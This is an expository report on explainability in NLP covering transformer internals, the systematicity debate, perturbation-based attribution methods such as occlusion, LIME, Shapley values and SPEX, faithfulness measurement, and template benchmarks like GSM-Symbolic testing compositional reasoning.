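# Representational and Practical Explainability in NLP: Do Transformers Form Abstract, Compositional Representations?

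## Two ways to explain a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, usually to the next word given the words so far. Engineers design the structure of a large network of simple numerical operations, and training on text sets the numbers inside it (the weights), so no one writes its rules by hand. Explainability, in natural language processing (NLP), means trying to describe what such a network does and why, in terms a person can follow. Researchers can study the numbers the network computes between input and output. They can also change the input text and observe how the output text changes, without looking inside the network.

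Both kinds of work bear on the old question of whether a neural network processes sentences using reusable parts. For example, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" use the same words to describe different events, and anyone who understands one sentence understands the other. A model might answer questions about both correctly in several quite different ways.

### From tokens to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers first developed for machine translation and parsing (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, this section treats "dogs", "chase" and "cats" as one token each. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in large models. The model also needs information about position. Without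 it, an attention step that covers the whole sentence would compute the same vector for "dogs" in "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", because it treats its input as an unordered collection.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer updates every vector in two steps. Attention comes first, and it is the step that moves information between positions. From the vector at position i the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each by multiplying with a matrix of learned weights. The weight that position i gives to position j is

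aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each i add up to 1. Position i receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, and the layer adds this, after one more learned matrix, to the vector already there. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the third position of "dogs chase cats" gives a weight of 0.7 to "chase", 0.2 to "dogs" and 0.1 to itself. Most of what arrives at "cats" then comes from the verb, and the updated vector can record that the cats are on the receiving end. A layer runs many such computations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each of them is an attention head. The second step is a small feed-forward network that transforms every position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities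 for the next token.

A representation is any of these intermediate vectors, which consist of the numbers the network computes at a given layer for an input or one of its tokens. In models that generate text, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In "dogs chase cats", the vector for "dogs" therefore cannot contain information about the verb at any layer, though it can in "cats chase dogs", where the verb comes first. A researcher looking for a representation of the subject role may have to examine the vector for the verb or a later token instead of the one for the noun.

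Heads in different layers can also work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads, which explain how a model can continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some heads find an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. This mechanism does not depend on which tokens A and B are.

### Abstract, compositional, systematic

Here, a representation is abstract if it stays the same across the words or contexts in which the thing it represents occurs. A model with an abstract representation of "subject" represents that role the same way whether dogs or cats occupy it, and a model with an abstract representation of "dogs" represents them the same way whether they chase or flee. Attention mixes context into nearly every vector, so the whole vector can hardly stay the same, and "the same" has to refer to some component of the vector that a researcher can isolate.

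A compositional representation of a whole is determined in a regular way by representations of its parts and their arrangement. If a model just added up the word vectors, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would have identical representations, because the sum doesn't record the arrangement. If it gave each sentence its own arbitrary vector, like a serial number, the two would be distinct, but nothing the model had learned about the first would help with the second. A compositional scheme avoids both problems by using the same representations of "dogs", "chase" and "cats" in both sentences and adding a record of which noun fills which role.

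Systematicity is a property of a system's abilities and does not directly describe its vectors. A system is systematic if, whenever it can handle one combination of parts, it can also handle the other lawful combinations of those parts. The serial-number scheme could look systematic on these two sentences alone if training happened to cover both.

### The argument for structured symbols

The classical argument for inferring compositional representations from systematic abilities comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn. Their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued that thought needs structured symbols. It opposed connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections and is the ancestor of today's language models. Connectionists and their opponents agreed that the mind has representations but disagreed about whether those representations have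 parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system "classical" if it meets two conditions. First, its complex representations contain simpler ones as constituents, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the constituents and how they fit together. Second, its processes respond to that structure, so a rule that derives P from "P and Q" works for every P and Q. They compare two toy machines that both infer "A" from "A&B". The first writes expressions on a tape, where "A&B" literally contains "A". In the second, a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". The "A&B" node has no parts. The ampersand is only in the label, which is there for the human reader, and changing the labels would not affect how the machine runs.

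Fodor and Pylyshyn consider whether a network could instead represent a sentence as a set of features, so that "John loves Mary" becomes {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This distinguishes the sentence from "Mary loves John", but it fails with two clauses, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" yields the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Richer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", fix this case but require about as many primitive features as there are sentences in the language. Also, if "John-subject" is a primitive, it is no more closely related to "John-object" than to any other feature, so the scheme does not explain why a mind that has one should have the other.

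Minds have both. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that any native speaker of English who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book could know only one of these sentences, since any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that native speakers can say both because the two sentences, and the thoughts they express, consist of the same parts. Their explanation also requires a word to make approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every expression in which it occurs, which they call the principle of compositionality. Idioms support the explanation because they are exceptions to this principle, and knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is not much help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

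An opponent of the inference from abilities to structure could stipulate that every network able to represent "a stands in relation R to b" can also represent the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks could be built this way, but reply that a stipulation explains nothing without a mechanism to enforce it, and that the only known mechanism is classical architecture. This argument has force for minds in general. It is weaker for a single trained language model, whose enormous training text may well include both dogs chasing cats and cats chasing dogs, so the model could have learned each separately. Good performance on familiar combinations therefore can't settle whether the model has the structure, and we need to test unfamiliar combinations or examine the model's internals.

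Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network can have structured representations if it is used to implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a general-purpose computer. But they denied that such a network would still be a rival to the classical theory of the mind. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the debate, puts the challenge as a dilemma: a connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to that hypothesis. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that structure could not be the principal disagreement, because connectionists had already made numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks.

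For anyone studying a transformer the dilemma loses most of its sting. Nobody has to settle whether a given structure counts as "mere implementation" in order to find out whether it exists. The useful inheritance is the second of the two conditions. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's account it is not enough for a system to contain structured expressions; the structure has to cause what the system does. (Fodor's criteria for concepts, from 1998, later served Lovering and Pavlick as the basis for tests of neural networks.)

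### Looking inside and changing the input

Representational explainability means describing how a model's internal representations are structured and used. Practical explainability means changing the model's inputs and analysing how its outputs change. Suppose a model reads one of the two sentences and answers the question "Who does the chasing?"

The practical approach starts with an input perturbation, a deliberate change to the text. Swapping the nouns in "dogs chase cats" should change the answer from "dogs" to "cats". The two sentences form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, here which animal chases which. The change in answer shows that the model's answer depends on word order, but not that the model has any notion of a subject, because the rule "name the first noun" gives the same two answers. So the researcher tries "it is cats that dogs chase", where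 the first noun is the wrong answer, and then perhaps replaces the dogs with a rare animal. Each perturbation rules out some hypotheses about how the output depends on the input, but doesn't reveal the steps in between.

A researcher on the representational side would run the model on many sentences of this shape and record the vectors at each layer. They would then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's representations, to tell chasers from the chased, and test it on nouns that were not in its training data. Success would mean that information about the role is present in a form common to different nouns. To test whether the model uses that information, the researcher can intervene by changing the vector while the model runs, so that the probe predicts the opposite role, and checking whether the model's answer flips.

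Neither label is standard, and surveys draw similar lines in other places. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) separates work on what knowledge a model encodes from work on why it makes a certain prediction. The "what" group contains probes, but also behavioural tests such as challenge sets, which are collections of examples that target particular phenomena. Testing a model on a thousand pairs of reversed sentences therefore falls in the "what" group, although it is practical explainability in this report's terms. The "why" group includes both deleting a word from the input and altering a vector inside the model. The paper's distinction between black-box and white-box methods is closer to the one used here. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, while white-box methods can also use the model's internal structures and representations.

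The word "mechanistic" is a poor substitute for "representational". Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of it, ranging from any research on AI interpretability to a strict technical sense that requires a causal account at the level of intermediate representations. The strict sense excludes behavioural testing, but also work that only describes how representations are arranged.

Both approaches are older than the transformer. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), a survey, discusses a network that Rumelhart and McClelland built in 1986 to learn the English past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland, two of the connectionists Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against, analysed the network's performance on various examples. They also built a version with only eight input and eight output units, small enough to describe exhaustively, and examined how certain rules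 showed up in its weights. By the time of the survey, these lines of work had become separate. Belinkov and Glass treat challenge sets, adversarial examples (inputs built to expose a network's weaknesses) and the linguistic information in networks as different themes.

They also report a result that shows why finding information in a network doesn't establish that the network uses it. Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a classifier on the sentence vectors of a translation system and could predict tense correctly about 90% of the time. The system's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time, so some of the information the classifier could read did not reach the output. Lyu and colleagues write that "what is known" does not imply "what is used", which is the same point as Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition but comes from engineering.

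### Faithfulness, and who needs it

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the example above, "The model output 'dogs' because dogs are the subject" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model was outputting the first noun. Lyu and colleagues cite work on recidivism, college admission and credit prediction in which an unfaithful explanation could do harm by hiding a model's reliance on race or gender. They also report that the field has no agreed way to measure faithfulness, so results from different studies are often incompatible.

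An explanation can also be faithful about what a model's answer depends on without showing how the model reaches it. For example, "The answer depends on the order of the nouns" is true both of the model that names the first noun and of one that works out who is doing what to whom. Whether such an explanation is sufficient depends on who is asking for it.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) describes what different groups want from explanations of language models. Developers want to find out why a model fails and fix it, which may involve tracing a fact to particular neurons and editing it there. Scientists from other fields, who use language models to study subjects such as the brain or public opinion, tend to want explanations that hold across a whole body of data. A patient or physician wants to understand a single decision. A regulator may only need to establish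 that a model performs equally well for two groups of people, and can do that without examining its internals.

To see whether practice matches these needs, Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers and used a language model to select the 2,009 relevant ones and label each by field and method. One author checked a sample of 100 by hand and found over 90% of the labels correct for each property. Explanations of how a model's internal components work were about five times as common in NLP as outside it. In healthcare, 66.5% of the papers explained individual predictions, compared with only 25% in neuroscience. Fields outside NLP generally showed little interest in model internals, except for neuroscience, where 64% of papers used probing, largely to align a model's representations with brain activity.

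These counts show what researchers publish, which is at best indirect evidence of what patients or loan applicants would ask for. Calderon and Reichart also attribute the popularity of some input-based methods outside NLP partly to easy-to-use software packages. Still, someone who has been refused a loan has little use for a description of the model's layers, and would be helped more by knowing which words in the application led to the refusal.

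## Explaining one output by changing the input

The most direct way to find out which words in a loan application led to a refusal is to delete each word in turn and run the model on what remains. If a refusal becomes much less likely without a word, that word mattered. Researchers call this occlusion. Two other widely used methods, LIME and Shapley values, also score each word's effect on one output, but they delete many different combinations of words.

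All three methods require the output to be a single number. For a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, this can be the probability of one category. For a model that writes text, researchers can take its answer to the full input and measure how probable that answer is after the deletion. Let N be the set of all n words in the text, and let v(S) be the output when the model receives only the words in a subset S. Some implementations delete the other words, while others replace them with a special mask token.

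For example, a classifier of film reviews might assign a probability of "positive" of 0.5 to an empty text, 0.9 to "good", 0.4 to "not" and 0.1 to "not good" (these numbers are invented).

### Occlusion

The occlusion score of word i is the output for the full text minus the output without that word:

v(N) − v(N \ {i})

"Good" gets 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and "not" gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The score for "good" is accurate in the narrow sense that this classifier rates "not good" lower than "not", but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier treats "good" as a negative word.

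Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied occlusion to networks that classified the sentiment of film reviews. (These were recurrent networks, the usual design before the transformer.) They measured the relative change in the network's loss, L = −log P(correct label), when a word w disappears:

(L without w − L) / L

The paper prints the two terms of the numerator in the opposite order, but its reported scores match the order used here. A positive score means the network did worse without the word. "Greatest" averaged 9.5 in the most accurate of three networks and 0.7 in the least accurate.

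The negative scores are more interesting, since they pick out words that misled the network. One review reads "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and its correct label is negative. Deleting "revelatory" reduced the loss by 90%. Another calls a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is strong praise, and there the misleading word was "bonehead". Li and colleagues found several patterns of this kind, including irony and wishes such as "i should be enjoying this". In each of them the context cancels or reverses what a word usually conveys. Occlusion helped to find these failures, but the researchers had to read the sentences to see what they had in common. (Kenneth Li and colleagues later adapted the idea to internal vectors, in latent saliency maps for a model of a board game.)

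### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present in the copy and 0 if it is absent, and the weight wᵢ is the word's score. Copies close to the original count for more. The fit minimises

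Σ π(z) · (v(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

where D(z) is the distance between the copy and the original text, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of words using the Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits weights for those words alone.

The choice of σ can greatly affect the scores. Suppose that "not good" has an influence of 1 in the fit, each one-word copy 0.5 and the empty text 0.25. "Good" then scores −0.07 and "not" −0.57. If all four texts count equally, the scores are +0.05 and −0.45, so the score for "good" changes sign although the classifier is the same. With a very small σ, the scores approach those of occlusion. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of such uncertainty in LIME and argues that users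 should not overlook it.

No choice of σ makes the fit exact here. When all four texts have equal influence, the linear model gives 0.275 for "not good" instead of 0.1, and it is off by the same amount on the other three. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest estimating the error on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user.

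Scores for single words are still good for catching a model that relies on the wrong words, because this doesn't require knowing how the words combine. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, so it would fail elsewhere. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

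### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. To apply them to a text, start from the empty text and add the words one at a time, in some order, noting how much the output changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value of the word is the average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

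The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. With two words there are two orders. "Good" adds 0.4 if it comes first and subtracts 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is the average, +0.05. "Not" subtracts 0.1 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its value is −0.45.

These two values add up to −0.4, exactly the difference between the empty text and "not good". The occlusion scores add up to −1.1, which corresponds to nothing in particular. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that give each word one additive score, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: an absent word scores zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word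 contributes at least as much as before in every context. Their own method, SHAP, estimates the values for a model's prediction. One version uses the same kind of regression as LIME, but gives a copy with k of the n words the influence

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The influence is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on both.

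The proof shows how to divide the credit if each word must get one number, but not that one number per word is enough. A second classifier could give 0.5 for the empty text, 0.55 for "good", 0.05 for "not" and 0.1 for "not good". In this classifier "good" always adds 0.05 and "not" always subtracts 0.45, so neither word changes the effect of the other. The Shapley values are again +0.05 and −0.45. Someone who saw only these scores could not tell this classifier from one in which "not" reverses "good".

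### Interactions between words

What separates the two classifiers is an interaction term. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, a software library for such calculations, define it for words i and j, when the words in T are already present, as

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the effect of adding both words minus the effects of adding each alone. In the first classifier it is 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.7, and in the second it is 0. In longer texts the result depends on T, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over every T, giving each T the weight 1 / [(n − 1) · C(n − 2, |T|)]. Similar formulas cover groups of three or more words.

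Muschalik and colleagues interpret a positive value as synergy, a negative one as redundancy and zero as independence. But "redundancy" describes "not good" poorly, because "not" reverses "good" instead of repeating it. Suppose the first classifier gives 0.9 to both "good" and "great", and 0.95 to "good, great". The interaction is then 0.95 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.35, which is also negative, but here the second word does repeat the first. Readers need to look at the four outputs behind the score to tell repetition from reversal.

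An interaction score alone is not enough to show compositional structure. The −0.7 could come from a general way of handling "not", or from a model that has learned "not good" as a unit, the way people learn an idiom. Both would give the same four numbers. Distinguishing them requires testing compositional generalisation by putting "not" in front of words it rarely accompanies.

### Finding interactions in long texts

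Calculating every interaction exactly requires running the model on all 2ⁿ subsets of the n words, which takes 65,536 runs for 16 words and more than a billion for 30. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can handle about 1,000 inputs, which may be words, sentences or image patches. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identifies the pair.

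SPEX starts from the fact that any such function v can be written exactly as a sum over groups of words T:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

The sign of each term depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of the words in T. The coefficient F(T) measures how much that group matters. For "not good" in the first classifier, the coefficient of the pair is −0.175, a quarter of the interaction term. There are as many coefficients as subsets, so the formula saves work only because most coefficients in trained networks have been found to be close to zero. The large ones usually belong to groups of fewer than five words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that only a small fraction of interactions are large.

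To find the large coefficients, SPEX arranges its masks so that each batch of runs yields sums of coefficients. Since nearly all coefficients are negligible, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the batch with systematically altered masks. Each alteration either flips the sign of the large coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in that coefficient's group, so the sequence of flips encodes the group. An error-correcting algorithm from telecommunications decodes the sequence even when the outputs are noisy. The result is a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if a model's output depends on a great many interactions at once.

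They also tried it on a modified trolley problem. The runaway trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP assigned the most harmful scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, which is a reasonable guess. If so, the strong interaction would be a sign of memorisation rather than careful reading, which illustrates the earlier point.

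SPEX takes about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method that needs about a tenth as many. The new method, also called ProxySPEX, relies on a second regularity, that a large interaction among several words usually comes with large interactions among subsets of them. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and 20 from an image-captioning task. For the strongest interactions, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member were also among the strongest. They used formulas that SPEX had already fitted well, so inputs on which SPEX fails could look different. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, to the model's outputs on masked texts and reads the interactions off the trees. *Proxy-Based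 Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also fits a stand-in that takes less compute than the model, and adds a correction based on the stand-in's remaining errors.

Butler and colleagues describe finding the combinations that matter as a precursor to asking how the model computes with them.

### Measuring faithfulness

If an explanation assigns the right scores, it should predict what the model does when words go missing. Kang and colleagues measure this with

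R² = 1 − Σ (v̂(S) − v(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²

where v̂(S) is the output that the explanation predicts, v(S) is the real output and v̄ is the average output. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For "not good", the best possible set of single-word scores reaches 0.63. The Shapley values reach only 0.25, because they have to match the empty and the full text exactly and are further off in between. Adding the interaction to the best single-word scores brings R² to 1.

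Kang and colleagues ran the test on three datasets: film reviews, questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph (DROP). They used a small sentiment classifier for the reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the questions. For each text they compared predicted and real outputs on 10,000 random masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score words or sentences one by one. Butler and colleagues add that SHAP had an R² below zero in these experiments, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

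The ProxySPEX comparison varied the number of model runs, one per mask. For a text with n inputs, each method could use α · n · log₂ n masks, with α between 2 and 8, and was tested on 1,000 further masks. ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than a Lasso fit to single inputs, and the Lasso fit stopped improving as the number of runs grew. With α = 8, explaining a 256-word review takes 16,384 runs.

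Another check removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. Here too, ProxySPEX picked out more influential inputs than the Lasso. Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX with human judgements on HotpotQA, where annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one case with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that this evidence is encouraging but limited, because the annotations don't record how the marked sentences combine and so cannot confirm the combination that SPEX reports. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

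Agreement with annotators is better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful, since a model could reach the right answer from the wrong sentences. Lyu and colleagues distinguish six kinds of faithfulness evaluation and observe that researchers typically use only one, sometimes relying on problematic assumptions.

### Texts that nobody would write

Most of these tests assume that a model's behaviour on altered text is evidence about its behaviour on ordinary text. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) summarises an objection from earlier work by Madsen and colleagues. Perturbation can produce inputs outside the distribution of texts that the model learned from, and this undermines explanations that depend on those inputs. When the output changes, the cause may be the missing word or just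 that the remaining text is unusual.

The example shows how this can distort a score. Almost no one writes a review containing only the word "not", so the first classifier's 0.4 for that text is close to arbitrary. If it had been 0.2, the Shapley value of "good" would have risen from 0.05 to 0.15 and the interaction would have shrunk from −0.7 to −0.5, even though the classifier's outputs for "good" and "not good" stayed the same.

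Measuring R² does not remove the problem, because the test texts also have words removed. A random mask keeps each word with probability one half, so nearly all masks of a 256-word review leave between 104 and 152 words. A high R² therefore mainly shows that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on reviews with about half their words missing. Occlusion stays much closer to the original text, but it can't detect most interactions.

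One reply is to replace words with natural alternatives instead of removing them. Conti and colleagues swap a token for the one with the most similar vector in the model's lookup table. In a model trained on film reviews, replacing punctuation and numbers moved the vectors least, and replacing rare words moved them more. They measured only this movement, so their results don't show that scores based on such swaps would be more faithful. Similar vectors also don't guarantee similar meanings. In their model, the nearest neighbours of "ashamed" were "embarrassed" and then "proud".

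Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP uses a more principled version of the same idea. It averages the model's output over all the values a missing word could have, given the words that remain. Their practical approximations often assume that the inputs are independent, which can produce the same odd combinations of words again. Even a perfect implementation would score "fails" close to zero in "never fails to impress", however much the model relied on it, because "fails" is the most natural word to fill the gap and the text would usually stay unchanged.

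The other reply is to train the model on texts with randomly masked words, so that masked text is no longer unfamiliar. The model's outputs on such text should then be less arbitrary. Some models, such as BERT, already learn by filling in masked words, although usually with far fewer words masked than in these tests. Retraining a model already in use, though, creates a different model, which may rely on different words. The approach therefore suits developers who plan for explanation from the start better than outsiders who want to examine an existing system.

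### Use in practice

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language models, most in industry and the rest at universities. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based methods, which estimate a word's influence from the model's internal derivatives. Their applications included matching CVs to jobs, detecting hate speech and explaining why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim. Eleven of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals.

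Dhaini and colleagues caution against generalising from such a small sample. They also recruited people with experience in explainability, so the interviews can't show how common these methods are among NLP practitioners. Even in this experienced group, most people were dissatisfied. Interviewees complained that they had no standard way to judge whether an explanation was good, that the methods took too much memory and time, and that applying them to large language models was infeasible. Some also had trouble with unmaintained libraries.

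The interviews ended in September 2024, before SPEX appeared, and interaction scores might not have made the interviewees happier. They wanted explanations that were faithful and simple enough for clients to understand. Interaction scores help with faithfulness, but Kang and colleagues concede that working through them by hand can be slow, and a client who struggles with a list of scored words will probably also struggle with a list of scored combinations.

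## Testing for compositional behaviour

To find out whether a classifier has a general rule for "not" or has only memorised "not good", a researcher has to state the rule, write many inputs it applies to, and work out the correct output for each before running the model. A system that builds its answers from reusable parts should follow the rule whichever words it is applied to.

### Minimal pairs

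An English verb agrees with its subject, which may not be the nearest noun. Pavlick's lecture *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks* uses the sentence "The dog that chases the cats ___ fast". The correct verb is "runs", but a model that matched the verb to the closest noun would give "run" the higher probability. The researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the two forms.

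This sentence still allows a shortcut, because "chases" is also singular and a model could copy its number. "The dog near the cats ___ fast" has no such clue. Changing "dog" to "dogs" gives a minimal pair, and a compositional system should switch from "runs" to "run" and make the equivalent change with other nouns and verbs. Minimal pairs can also test meaning. Between "Ann is older than Bea" and "Ann is younger than Bea", a model asked who is older should change its answer from Ann to Bea.

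Pavlick reports a subject-verb agreement experiment she ran with Wei, Garrette and Linzen. They trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text altered to control how often each verb form occurred. The test included natural sentences and odd ones, such as "The astronomer of the first session that year" followed by "perform" or "performs". BERT's error rate depended on how often the correct verb form had occurred in training and, separately, on how common that form was compared with its competitor. A rule about singular and plural would not depend on word frequency, so at first sight BERT seemed to have learned facts about particular words instead of the rule.

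BERT is far smaller than the models of 2025 and 2026, and its error rates can't be used to predict theirs. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on the largest current models, because they can't control how often "runs" occurs in the training data.

### Templates

A template is a text with slots, plus a formula for the answer. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one about a cook who peels n₁ pieces of food a minute and sautés n₂ pieces in t minutes. The time she needs for a given total is

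total / n₁ + (total / n₂) · t

If Sophia peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, 120 shrimps take her 20 + 40 = 60 minutes. If Claire peels 10 onions a minute and sautés 50 in 8 minutes, 200 onions take her 20 + 32 = 52 minutes. These problems have different names, foods and numbers, but the same steps solve both. A system that has learned the steps should do equally well on every version, apart from arithmetic errors.

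The template comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, a benchmark by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the range of scores on the new versions. Gemma2-9B's score fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (95% and 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that some original questions had leaked into the training data.

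They also made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Another version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the longest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the answer down to $18. As the problems got longer, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% and then to 41.8% for the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B, but stayed above 92% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

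The longer problems are a weaker test than the reworded ones because they change the required reasoning. A compositional system that occasionally made mistakes would also do worse on them. At 95% reliability per step, it would solve about 90% of two-step problems and 66% of eight-step ones. Constant reliability would not explain why Gemma lost more from the second extra clause than from the first, but Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that a clause does not always add exactly one step.

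They also tested models on GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with an added clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini. Giving the models eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause did not restore the stronger models' accuracy, although some weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

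### Do the drops hold up?

Part of the evidence is statistically weak. When Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the drop from GSM8K was significant, they treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, although it came from only 100 questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 95% on the originals and 91.7% on the new versions. The 95% score has a standard error of about 2 points, so much of that gap could be due to chance. In an ICLR blog post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this procedure. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the drops would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they did not accept those assumptions.

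Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models. Fifty versions of one question are not fifty independent tests, so they fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + difficulty of the template + effect of being a new version

and found a significant effect for only 8 of the 20 models. They also noticed that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. When they added the size of the numbers to the formula, the effect lost its significance for four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, did as well on the new versions as on the originals once it could write a Python program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. Its trouble was probably with calculation and not with choosing the steps.

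A non-significant drop may still be real, especially with so few original questions, and averages over random versions can hide failures. Mondorf and colleagues searched for difficult versions instead. Their program changes one slot at a time and keeps the versions for which the internal vectors of the model's response are furthest from those of its own correct responses. On the versions explored by this search, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 9.0% lower than on the original problems, compared with 2.2% lower on random versions. For Llama-3.1-70B, the drop on the explored versions was only 2.3%. The search favours responses that are likely to be wrong, so its results show that failures exist, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. Some of the errors it found were minor arithmetic slips.

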